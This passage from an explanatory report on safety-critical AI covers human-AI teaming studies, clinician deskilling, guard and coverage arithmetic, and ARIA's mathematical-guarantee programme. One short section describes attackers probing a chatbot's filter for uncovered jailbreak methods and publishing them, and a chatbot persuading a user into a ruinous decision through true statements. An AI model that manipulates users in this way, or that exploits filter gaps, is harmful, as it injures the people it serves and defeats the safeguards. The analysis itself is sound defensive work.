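When dangers are rare, a second checker adds far more false alarms than real ones. If 100 of 100,000 cases are dangerous and the covariance is 0.03, the second checker finds six more dangers and raises about 4,700 more false alarms. Of all the alarms, only about one in 100 is real.

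Radpour treats a false alarm as friction and a missed hazard as the catastrophe. That is usually true for a single case. But people who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may start to dismiss them without looking (alarm fatigue), and then they will dismiss some of the real ones too. A Norwegian trial of AI that marks growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, gives a hint of this. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention that some doctors found the system's sound disturbing and that false markings could be exhausting, but did not measure whether anyone missed a growth as a result.

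### Why people check differently beside an AI

If people kept working exactly as before and acted on every alarm, a second checker could never increase the number of missed dangers. But in most arrangements a person makes the final decision after seeing what the AI found. Strigini and colleagues therefore also use a formula with two human miss rates:

dangers missed = (1 − m_A) × h₁ + m_A × h₂

where h₁ is the person's miss rate on dangers that the AI flags, and h₂ is the rate on dangers that it doesn't flag.

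For example, a person working alone might miss 10% of dangers, and an AI might also miss 10%. With the AI's help, the person misses only 5% of the dangers it flags, but looks less carefully when it flags nothing and misses 55% of the unflagged ones. Together they miss 4.5% + 5.5% = 10% of all dangers, the same as the person alone. If the person missed 70% of the unflagged dangers, the total would rise to 11.5%, which is worse than the person working alone.

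Strigini and colleagues use an invented example with realistic figures to show why a better AI may help so little. Nine in ten cancers are easy to see, and the AI misses 7% of these. Cutting that to 0.7% lowers the share of all cancers that readers miss when using the AI only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers whether or not the AI flags them. The same tenfold improvement on difficult cancers lowers the share to 17.1%. Even with a perfect AI, readers would miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss correct markings.

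It can be rational to look less carefully when the AI is silent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a rational user whose threshold for acting depends on whether the machine raises an alarm. Suppose one case in 100 is dangerous, and the AI misses 10% of dangers and raises false alarms in 5% of safe cases. The chance of danger is about 1 in 6.5 after an alarm and about 1 in 940 without one, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before stopping work when there is no alarm. This policy can be the best overall and still make the person more likely to miss the dangers that the AI misses.

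People also rely on machines in ways that are harder to justify. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn in *Why Are People’s Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* that "over-reliance" covers several mechanisms, and that training aimed at one may leave the others in place. For example, an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges needs a different remedy from one who sees a problem on them but trusts the computer instead.

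In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38, about 7% of all assessments, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

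A larger pathology trial found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy improved more often than it fell after AI help. It fell in 32 observations, or 0.6%, and only 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. The two results may reflect how often each AI was wrong more than how readily each group of pathologists accepted its mistakes, because fewer mistakes give pathologists fewer chances to adopt one. An assessor who wants to know what will happen when the AI is wrong has to examine those cases separately.

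Explanations of AI advice don't reliably protect people from its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with a visual explanation.

### What experiments on teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

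Two tasks from a single experiment show how this can happen. The participants, the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Across all the experiments, people and AI working together did better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. In the hotel task, giving a person the final decision on the AI's answers raised the error rate from 27% to 31%.

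Most of that evidence predates today's AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. Teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, teams underperformed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

A no-worse standard requires comparing the team of a person and an AI with the process without AI, and on average the team does better. Comparing the team with the better of the person or the AI working alone shows whether keeping a person in the process improves the results, and on average it doesn't. This weakens the case for any rule that treats human review as a safeguard in itself.

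Neither average is enough to predict what would happen in a control room. Each combines measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied enormously between experiments. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

Trials with doctors have had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports in its title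 that AI can both raise accuracy and mislead doctors, so higher average accuracy doesn't rule out new mistakes.

How people and AI divide the work may matter more than whether they work together. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too, so this association doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

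### When people lose practice

People who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

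The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, and patients in the two periods differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss among clinicians.

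The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill, though some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko,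 Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better quality in the later work of doctors who had learned with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

Even a temporary loss of skill weakens the fallback, because people are out of practice while the AI is in use, and that is when it may suddenly fail. Suppose an operator missed 10% of dangers before the AI arrived, misses 4% with it, and now misses 15% when it is switched off. If outages come at random, the operator would miss more dangers overall than before only if the AI were off more than half the time. But outages may coincide with danger. A power cut could both disable the AI and start an emergency, which the operator would then face with a 15% miss rate instead of the original 10%.

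Loss of skill also distorts the baseline. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that gap could have arisen because doctors who were used to AI did worse without it. In an extreme case, doctors might find adenomas in 30% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 30% with AI and 24% without it. A trial run after the introduction would show a gain of six percentage points from AI, although patients were no better off than before. To avoid this, an organisation can measure its staff before they first use the AI, or compare them with similar staff who have never used it.

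### Four ways to combine a person and an AI

The same AI can reduce risk in one arrangement and increase it in another.

| Arrangement | Errors that can fall | Errors that can rise | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra alarm | Lapses of attention | False alarms, and misses when the AI is silent | The person's miss rate on dangers the AI misses, with the AI running |
| AI as second reader | Dangers that one reader misses | Joint misses, if the AI replaces a person whose errors were more different | Joint misses, compared with two people, and mistakes in settling disagreements |
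| AI as triage | Misses caused by tiredness or haste | Dangers in cases that nobody looks at | Dangers among the cases the AI clears |
| A person approving AI decisions | AI mistakes that the person catches | Correct decisions that the person overturns, and delay | How often the person catches planted mistakes and overturns correct decisions |

An AI used as an extra alarm works best if the person looks at each case before seeing the AI's result. Strigini and colleagues point out that looking at the case and the result together is faster but can bias the person, and that people may end up doing this even when told not to. Software could enforce the order by hiding the AI's result until the person has recorded a judgement. Ghanem cites research in which such designs reduced over-reliance. The extra time this takes has to count as part of the process.

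When a person and an AI both check for dangers, the more accurate AI isn't always the better choice, because the person may miss most of the same dangers it does. For example, two people might each miss 10% of dangers, with 4% missed by both. If an AI that misses only 5% replaces one of them, but the remaining person also misses nine-tenths of what it misses, the share missed by both rises to 4.5%. An AI that misses 15%, independently of the person, would reduce that share to 1.5%. The overall miss rate also depends on how disagreements are settled. With the original two people, 12% of dangers are caught by only one of them. If a third person wrongly dismisses a fifth of those, the process misses 6.4% of dangers overall, not 4%.

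Triage reduces the number of cases people have to look at, but they must use the time saved to catch enough extra dangers to make up for those the AI clears. Suppose 100,000 cases contain 100 dangers, and staff used to miss ten of them. If the AI clears 60,000 cases, including three dangerous ones, staff must reduce their own miss rate from 10% to about 7% to keep the total missed at ten. Checking the cleared cases is hard because dangers among them should be very rare. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1 in 20,000 are dangerous would require checking 60,000 cases, as many as the AI cleared, and finding no dangers. The Swedish breast screening trial avoided this problem because at least one radiologist still read every image.

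When a person approves the AI's decisions, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If an AI is wrong once in 100 decisions, and a reviewer corrects half of those errors but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.49%. The more accurate the AI becomes, the fewer correct decisions reviewers can overturn before adding more errors than they remove.

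This formula counts both kinds of error equally, which is often wrong. If the reviewer can only stop an action, and stopping is safe, a mistaken veto wastes time or money but injures nobody. Requiring approval is therefore a good safeguard when an AI proposes restarting a chemical reactor, since the plant can stay shut down while someone checks. It is a poor safeguard when pressure is already rising and doing nothing is also dangerous. Kandikatla and Radeljić note that review can delay urgent decisions, and they cite the scholar Ben Green's argument that people cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. Governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons also rest partly on the assumption that people can perform such oversight.

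Measuring c requires mistakes for reviewers to catch, and a good AI rarely makes any. Ghanem therefore recommends planting some, which also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, and also recommends letting reviewers practise without the AI. At the hypothetical plant, a supervisor could add a few wrong recommendations to each week's work in a simulator and record how many the operators approve.

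### When reviewers cannot keep up

All four arrangements assume that people have time to check. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models what happens when they don't. In the model, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and sends the riskier ones to a team of people. Sometimes the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because conditions have changed since its training, and more cases then need human review.

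Suppose 100 cases arrive every hour, and people normally have to review 20 of them for safety. Five reviewers who each handle six cases an hour can keep up. Then the AI becomes less reliable, and 60 cases an hour need review. After two hours, 60 cases are waiting. Once the AI recovers, the team can clear only ten extra cases an hour, so the backlog lasts another six hours.

Wang and Rachev prove that if the average number of cases that need review exceeds what the team can handle, then whatever the policy, either the queue grows without limit or the AI decides cases that it shouldn't. In this example, the team reaches capacity when the AI is unreliable a quarter of the time. The owner then has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, because adjusting the AI's threshold for asking for help cannot solve the problem.

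Staying within the boundary isn't enough for dangerous work, because a team can keep up on average and still leave an urgent case waiting for hours. According to Koopman, Waymo's support for its cars had a similar problem during San Francisco's power cut. In Wang and Rachev's model, the lowest-cost policy also sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows, so the AI decides some cases that it would have sent to a person during a quiet hour. To keep the risk constant, the owner has to forbid this and slow the work down instead.

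The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and always work at the same speed. Real reviewers may hurry when they see a long queue. If they start approving cases without reading them, the backlog shrinks and the process appears to have recovered. The owner therefore needs to track how many planted mistakes reviewers catch on the busiest days, as well as how many cases are waiting.

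## Conventional guards and mathematical guarantees

Human reviewers get tired, hurry or fall behind, so engineers often have a machine check the AI instead. The machine can be much simpler than the AI, because recognising a dangerous action is often easier than choosing the best one. An AI that makes mistakes can then be part of a process that rarely harms anyone.

### How a guard works

A guard is a separate, simpler component that blocks or overrides unsafe outputs of an AI component. At the hypothetical chemical plant, it could work like this:

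1. Every second, the AI controller reads the gauges and proposes a setting for the feed valve.
2. The guard reads its own pressure sensor and calculates the highest pressure that could follow from that setting.
3. If the result lies within a safe range, which engineers call the safe envelope, the guard passes the setting on to the valve.
4. If it doesn't, the guard discards the setting and a fallback takes over. The fallback could be the old controller or a command to close the valve.

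The guard has to allow for delay. Suppose the vessel must stay below 20 bar, the pressure can rise by half a bar a second, and the valve takes four seconds to close. The guard then has to step in at 18 bar. The Bureau of Indian Standards report on AI in safety equipment recommends barrier functions for systems like this. A barrier function marks out the conditions from which the fallback can still keep the plant safe, and the guard switches to the fallback before the plant leaves those conditions.

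The fallback also needs testing in the conditions where it would take over. An old controller that ran the plant well for years may never have had to take control at 18 bar with the valve wide open.

If engineers set the limits too tightly, the AI does only what the guard would have allowed anyway, and the owner gains nothing from it. A guard can itself use machine learning, for instance to detect inputs unlike anything in the AI's training data. The engineers then have to show that the guard is independent enough of the AI not to make the same mistakes. They can't rely on the AI's own confidence scores alone, because image classifiers and similar models often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for cars that would detect such failures and put the car into a safe state.

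### Why coverage matters most

Let u be the rate at which the AI produces unsafe outputs, c the share of those hazards that the guard covers, and q the chance that the guard fails when it meets a hazard it covers. The remaining rate of hazards is

u × [(1 − c) + c × q]

The first term represents the hazards the guard was never built to stop, and the second represents those it should have stopped but didn't. If c is 0.99 and q is 0.001, the bracket comes to 0.01099, so the guard reduces hazards by a factor of about 91, rather than the 1,000 you would expect from q alone.

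| Share of hazards covered, c | Failures on demand, q | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 91 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 |
| 99% | None | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 | 909 |

A guard that covers 99% of hazards can provide a protection factor of at most 100, even if it never fails. The safety integrity level on a guard's certificate concerns only q, so a buyer could pay for a better level and get almost no extra protection. The plant in the earlier example needed a protection factor of 15,000, so a guard working alone would have to cover more than 99.993% of hazards.

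A guard with a factor of 91 can still be very useful in front of other protection. The AI controller in the first example added 0.2 dangerous rises in pressure a year, so the trip and relief valve together had to improve from a factor of 2,000 to 4,000. With the guard, the AI adds only about 0.0022 a year, and the trip and relief valve need a factor of 2,022. But this assumes that they work as well against what the guard misses as against everything else. If the AI's remaining mistakes overheat the contents without raising the pressure, a guard, a trip and a relief valve that respond only to pressure will all miss them.

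Testers can measure q by presenting the guard with hazards it was built to stop. Coverage is much harder to measure. An independent team could run the AI in a detailed simulator, collect every run that ends in harm, and count how many the guard would have prevented. By the 3/n rule, a guard that prevented the harm in all of 300 such runs would support a claim of 99% coverage. A claim of 99.99% would require 30,000 runs, again with every harm prevented. The simulator would still leave out any hazard that nobody thought to include. Coverage can also change when the developer updates the AI, because the new version may make different mistakes.

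Shared parts can also raise q. If the AI and the guard read the same faulty pressure sensor, the AI proposes too much feed and the guard approves it for the same reason. Testers therefore need to measure q in the situations where the AI goes wrong, not just on a random selection of high pressures.

If the owner could have put the same guard around the old controller, an assessor should compare the two controllers with the guard on both.

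### How the guidance sorts AI

The Bureau of Indian Standards report combines its three classes of AI technology with a scale for how the AI is used. The examples in this table are from the hypothetical plant.

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | AI decides when to trip the feed valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | AI checks the trip's sensors for drift |
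| B1 and B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system | AI helps write the trip's software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | AI regulates the feed and so changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI on a separate computer predicts when a pump needs servicing |

At levels A1 to C, Class II AI needs extra methods, and no known methods are enough for Class III. At level D, existing standards are enough for any AI, even one that keeps learning while it runs. This gives designers a strong reason to keep AI away from the safety function and leave that function to conventional equipment.

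The guidance is not binding, and its successor was still under development in October 2026, according to *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026).

Flehmig and colleagues designed an AI system for ships that take on compressed hydrogen as fuel. Hydrogen has no colour or smell and can burn at concentrations as low as 4% in air. Existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a full physical simulation of a leak takes hours. The AI estimates the size of a leak from the first sensor readings and forecasts within seconds how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. Operators can use the forecast to act early. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves whatever the AI has predicted.

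The researchers had no data from a real ship, so they used published measurements of hydrogen in an open-ended channel. The average error in the forecast concentration was about 1.8 times the precision of the sensors. They think the system could give useful early warnings, but they haven't tested it with operators.

They put their AI at level D because the shutdown doesn't depend on it, but that is debatable. The forecast is meant to let operators act before a shutdown is needed, and the guidance's example of level C is a change in how often a safety system has to act. The forecast could also make shutdowns more frequent, if a reassuring forecast led operators to wait. The level matters because level C would require the extra methods, or might rule the AI out altogether.

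### Braband and Schäbe's two ways out

Jens Braband of the train maker Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland base their argument on IEC 61508, a standard that isn't specific to railways. The standard recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Braband and Schäbe read this as a warning about systems that change themselves unpredictably after a fault. They consider an AI that has been the controller from the start a different case, which engineers can assess if its errors are statistically predictable.

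They show what this would involve with a very simple classifier, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. At SIL 1, a safety function may fail in at most one demand in ten. They allot half of that 10% to the hardware and half to the classifier. The classifier's 5% is split again, with 2.5% for its expected error rate and 2.5% for the uncertainty from having learned its settings from a limited sample. They also assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which a real developer would have to justify. The mathematics is already complicated for one measurement, and a camera image contains millions of them.

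A good operating record could in principle replace this analysis. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million hours without a failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. A single machine would need about 34,000 years of continuous operation to reach the SIL 4 requirement.

They see two ways to avoid the problem. A company can use AI only where its mistakes can't injure anyone, or it can add a simple conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. Safety then depends entirely on that system, so it needs the full SIL and the AI needs none. This is sound if the system catches every kind of dangerous decision (c = 1 in the formula), but a SIL doesn't guarantee that.

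They also suggest that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. The experiments on people working with AI make that hard to accept without measuring how often the person actually overrides the system.

### A simulated robot and the cost of caution

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS tested a set of guards for the Japanese company Hitachi. The institute's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the test, a simulation in which a robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its space in various ways. The arm had learned its movements by trial and error, which does not guarantee that it will avoid the worker.

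The researchers listed the ways the AI could go wrong and added a protective measure for each important one. They then ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece in the right place. Every measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. This suggests that the measures covered different hazards, and covering different hazards is the best way to raise c.

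The robot also finished its task less often, because the guards sometimes stepped in when the AI would have been safe without them. Fraunhofer IKS judged the loss of productivity acceptable but gave no percentages for it or for the gain in safety, so readers can't weigh the two. The worker was simulated too, and the test did not compare the AI with the process a factory would use without it, such as a conventionally programmed robot behind a fence. The test therefore shows that guards make this AI safer, but not that the AI with its guards is as safe as the process it would replace.

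Unnecessary interventions can themselves become a safety problem. Suppose one AI output in 100,000 is unsafe, and the guard wrongly blocks one safe output in 1,000. The plant then has about 100 needless stops for each unsafe output. Restarting a chemical plant can be dangerous, so the comparison should include those stops. A manager who is losing production may also loosen the guard's limits, or switch it off, which makes q equal to 1.

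### When there is nothing safe to fall back on

A robot arm can usually stop, but an airliner over the ocean can't, so its guard needs a fallback that keeps the plane flying. The guard must switch to the fallback while the aircraft is still in a condition the fallback can handle. An ordinary autopilot could be the fallback in cruise, but in the last seconds before landing there may be no time to switch.

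A state that is safe for one machine can be unsafe when many machines are in it at once. Waymo's cars that stopped for confirmation during San Francisco's power cut were each fairly safe, but together they got in the way of emergency vehicles.

For some decisions, no output is safe. If an AI reports a missile attack and a guard suppresses the report, leaders may miss a real attack. If the guard passes the report on, they may act on a false alarm. A guard can require confirmation from separate sensors, but it still has no safe output when the sensors disagree.

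Other harms are difficult to define in advance. A full risk calculation needs a list of every harmful event, but Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue in *From nuclear safety to LLM security* that nobody can write such a list for systems built on language models, especially when people are attacking the system. Without that list, nobody can calculate c either.

Advice is hard to filter because its safety can depend on who receives it. A filter can stop a chatbot from giving out a recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe looks much the same whoever asks for it. But "take two of these tablets" is good advice for one patient and could kill another, and the difference may be something the patient never mentioned. Persuasion is even harder to guard against, because a chatbot could talk someone into a ruinous decision over several weeks using only true statements, and a guard that checked each message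 would have nothing to block.

Attackers reduce effective coverage by looking for gaps. If a filter covers 99% of the methods for getting a dangerous answer, someone who tries 100 methods at random has a 63% chance of finding one it doesn't cover. They can then publish that method, and the filter won't stop anyone who uses it.

Gutfraind and Bier recommend borrowing from a catalogue of more than 100 strategies that engineers, doctors and others use when they can't estimate probabilities. These include combining several kinds of filter, adding safety margins and handing over to a person when something unusual happens. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by a language model, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. Such measures probably lower the risk, but they don't produce a number to compare with the risk of the old process. Evidence that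 the new process meets a no-worse standard would have to come from trials or use.

### Proving a bound on harm

A more ambitious approach is to prove mathematically that the chance of harm stays below a limit. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out this plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple wanted advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", which would let another AI act only within limits that people had agreed and a computer had verified.

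The method needs three things. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. For the pressure vessel, it would contain equations for how feed, temperature and valve settings change the pressure, and how much each could vary. The second is a safety specification, such as "the chance of exceeding 20 bar in a year is at most 1 in 10,000". The third is a proof that the AI controller meets the specification in every situation the model allows. The proof comes as a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

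One kind of certificate gives every possible state of the plant a danger score, V, which is never negative and is at least 1 in any state that counts as harmful. The proof has to show that, whatever the plant's present state, the controller's next action doesn't raise the score on average:

average of V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

The chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then no more than V(starting state). A gambler who starts with £1, never borrows and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever having £10,000. By the same reasoning, if the plant starts with a score of 0.0001, its chance of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 1 in 10,000.

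Finding a suitable score for a complicated plant can be extremely hard, but checking that a proposed score meets the conditions is much easier. Engineers can therefore let an AI search for a score without trusting it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current version of the programme's plan, Ammann hopes to train neural networks to find scores that nobody could write by hand.

Dalrymple contrasts this with ordinary testing, in which evaluators put a finite list of questions to an AI system. Testing can reveal problems but can't rule them out, because users may ask questions that weren't on the list. A proof covers every case in the mathematical model, including those nobody has tried.

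The specification can also be a comparison. Ammann mentions limiting the chance of harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. A no-worse standard needs a different comparison, because a plant without the AI would still be running under its old controller. Engineers would have to model that process too, with its operators, and prove that

chance of harm with AI ≤ k × chance of harm without AI

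where k is the share of the old risk that may remain. The operators would probably be the hardest part to model.

### What ARIA has demonstrated

Dalrymple planned to challenge three common doubts: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that AI with mathematical guarantees couldn't compete with ordinary AI, and that nobody would use it. By its end, the programme was meant to show an AI doing better than existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid. That would have come close to testing the condition that AI must leave less risk than the process without it.

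In April 2025, nine teams began work on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple said the agency had since stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the method because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway.

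ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight new projects that will share £22 million to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. The £59 million programme ends in late 2027.

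As of November 2026, ARIA listed no AI running a real grid, factory or supply chain under a mathematical guarantee. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and begun testing applications with companies. The original claim about physical systems has therefore not been demonstrated. ARIA said it made the change because of the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the change isn't evidence that the method failed.

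### A proof is only as good as its model

The main criticism of the approach is that a proof covers only what the model and the specification contain. If the model of the vessel leaves out corrosion, a corroded wall could burst at 15 bar even if the proof is correct. The National Academies found that machine learning can lack even a basic specification, since nobody knows how to define mathematically that an image contains a car. Their 2025 report also found that methods for proving that a network resists small changes to its input apply only to narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large networks.

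In the formula for guards, let c now be the share of real hazards that the model and the specification include. A proof can bring q, the failure rate on those hazards, close to zero, but it doesn't change c. With 99% coverage, replacing a guard that fails once in 1,000 demands with a proof that never fails improves the reduction from 91-fold to 100-fold.

Supporters of the method accept the point but reply that people can audit a model and a specification, while nobody can read the billions of numbers in a neural network and see whether it is safe. They add that the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers who aren't sure how fast a reaction runs, for example, can prove the result for a range of speeds. The system can also keep checking the model while it runs. Ammann describes a monitor that compares new observations with the model and a backup controller that takes over if something looks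 wrong, with one proof covering the AI, the monitor and the backup.

These replies are convincing where the physics is well understood and trouble shows up early, but weaker against a hidden fault. Suppose the model assumes the relief pipe is clear, but ice has blocked it. Every reading matches the model until the relief valve opens and nothing comes out, and a backup that relies on the same pipe can't help.

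### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for most projects. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Proving its 9,300 lines of code correct took about 27 person-years, or roughly one person-year for every 340 lines. In a US defence programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, expert attackers failed to break verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that could carry a crew. This was evidence that the software resisted hacking, but helicopters can also crash for other reasons.

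AI has reduced the work needed to prove that programs are correct. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote programs and valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, the group behind the proof checker Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer. The new version comes with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

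For dangerous activities, the most practical use of mathematical proof is probably to verify the guard and leave the AI itself unproved. A guard is an ordinary program of modest size, and proofs for such programs now take much less work. Engineers used to keep guards very simple, partly so that they could verify them. If verification is easy, a guard at the chemical plant could also take account of temperature, the mixture of chemicals and the state of neighbouring vessels. It would then cover more hazards, so easier proofs could indirectly raise c as well as lower q.

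Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. The zlib theorem, for example, covers files that the program itself has compressed, but doesn't specify what should happen when someone sends a damaged file. A specification can also be so weak that a useless system meets it. If it requires only that the pressure stay below 20 bar, a controller can meet it by never opening the feed valve. Dalrymple therefore wanted specifications to cover success at the task as well as safety.

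The difficulty may grow as AI gets faster. Even if AI agents can produce thousands of proofs a day, people still have to read what each one proves and decide whether its assumptions are true of the actual plant. Ammann wants software to help them by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. An independent team will attack ARIA's cybersecurity projects in every eight-week round of work. This tests the specifications well, because a successful attack on software with a valid proof would show that the proof left something out. A chemical plant has no such quick test, since a hazard missing from the specification might not appear for decades.

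### Which activities suit which approach

Guards work best when a few measurements can distinguish safe conditions from dangerous ones and stopping is harmless. Proofs need an accurate model and a precise definition of harm. Developers can use both in one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| Activity | Guard | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Software with exact rules, such as compression or a firewall | Useful as a second layer | Well suited, because people can write down the correct behaviour |
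| Controlling a chemical vessel | Well suited, if closing the feed is safe | Well suited to the guard, and to the process if engineers know the chemistry |
| A robot arm near people | Well suited, if sensors detect people reliably | Can cover the arm's movements, but not whether a camera will recognise a person |
| Balancing an electricity grid | Can enforce limits, but disconnecting equipment may spread the failure | Promising, though ARIA has shown no live system |
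| Flying an airliner in cruise | Suitable only with a fallback that keeps flying | Can cover the flight controls better than the crew |
| Driving | Can prevent some collisions, but stopping isn't always safe | Limited by how well anyone can model other road users |
| Warning of a nuclear attack | Can demand confirmation, but has no safe output | Can cover the software, but not whether an attack is real |
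| Medical advice and persuasion | Can block only harms that somebody has listed | Unsuitable until somebody can define the harm |

Many activities have some parts whose safety can be proved and others whose safety has to be tested. In a car, a guard can enforce a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, and engineers can prove that this distance is long enough to stop in, provided that the brakes and the road surface are as good as the model assumes. If the camera doesn't detect the vehicle, the guard has no distance to enforce. The developer still has to run road tests to show how often that happens.

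## Permission, staged release and withdrawal

No trial, simulation or proof covers every way an AI could cause harm, so whoever permits its use must decide with incomplete evidence. Operators in several dangerous industries present their safety evidence in a structured argument called a safety case. The UK formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965.

### A comparative safety case

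Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Under a no-worse standard, the case must also include a baseline, a list of assumptions and a list of events that would defeat the claim.

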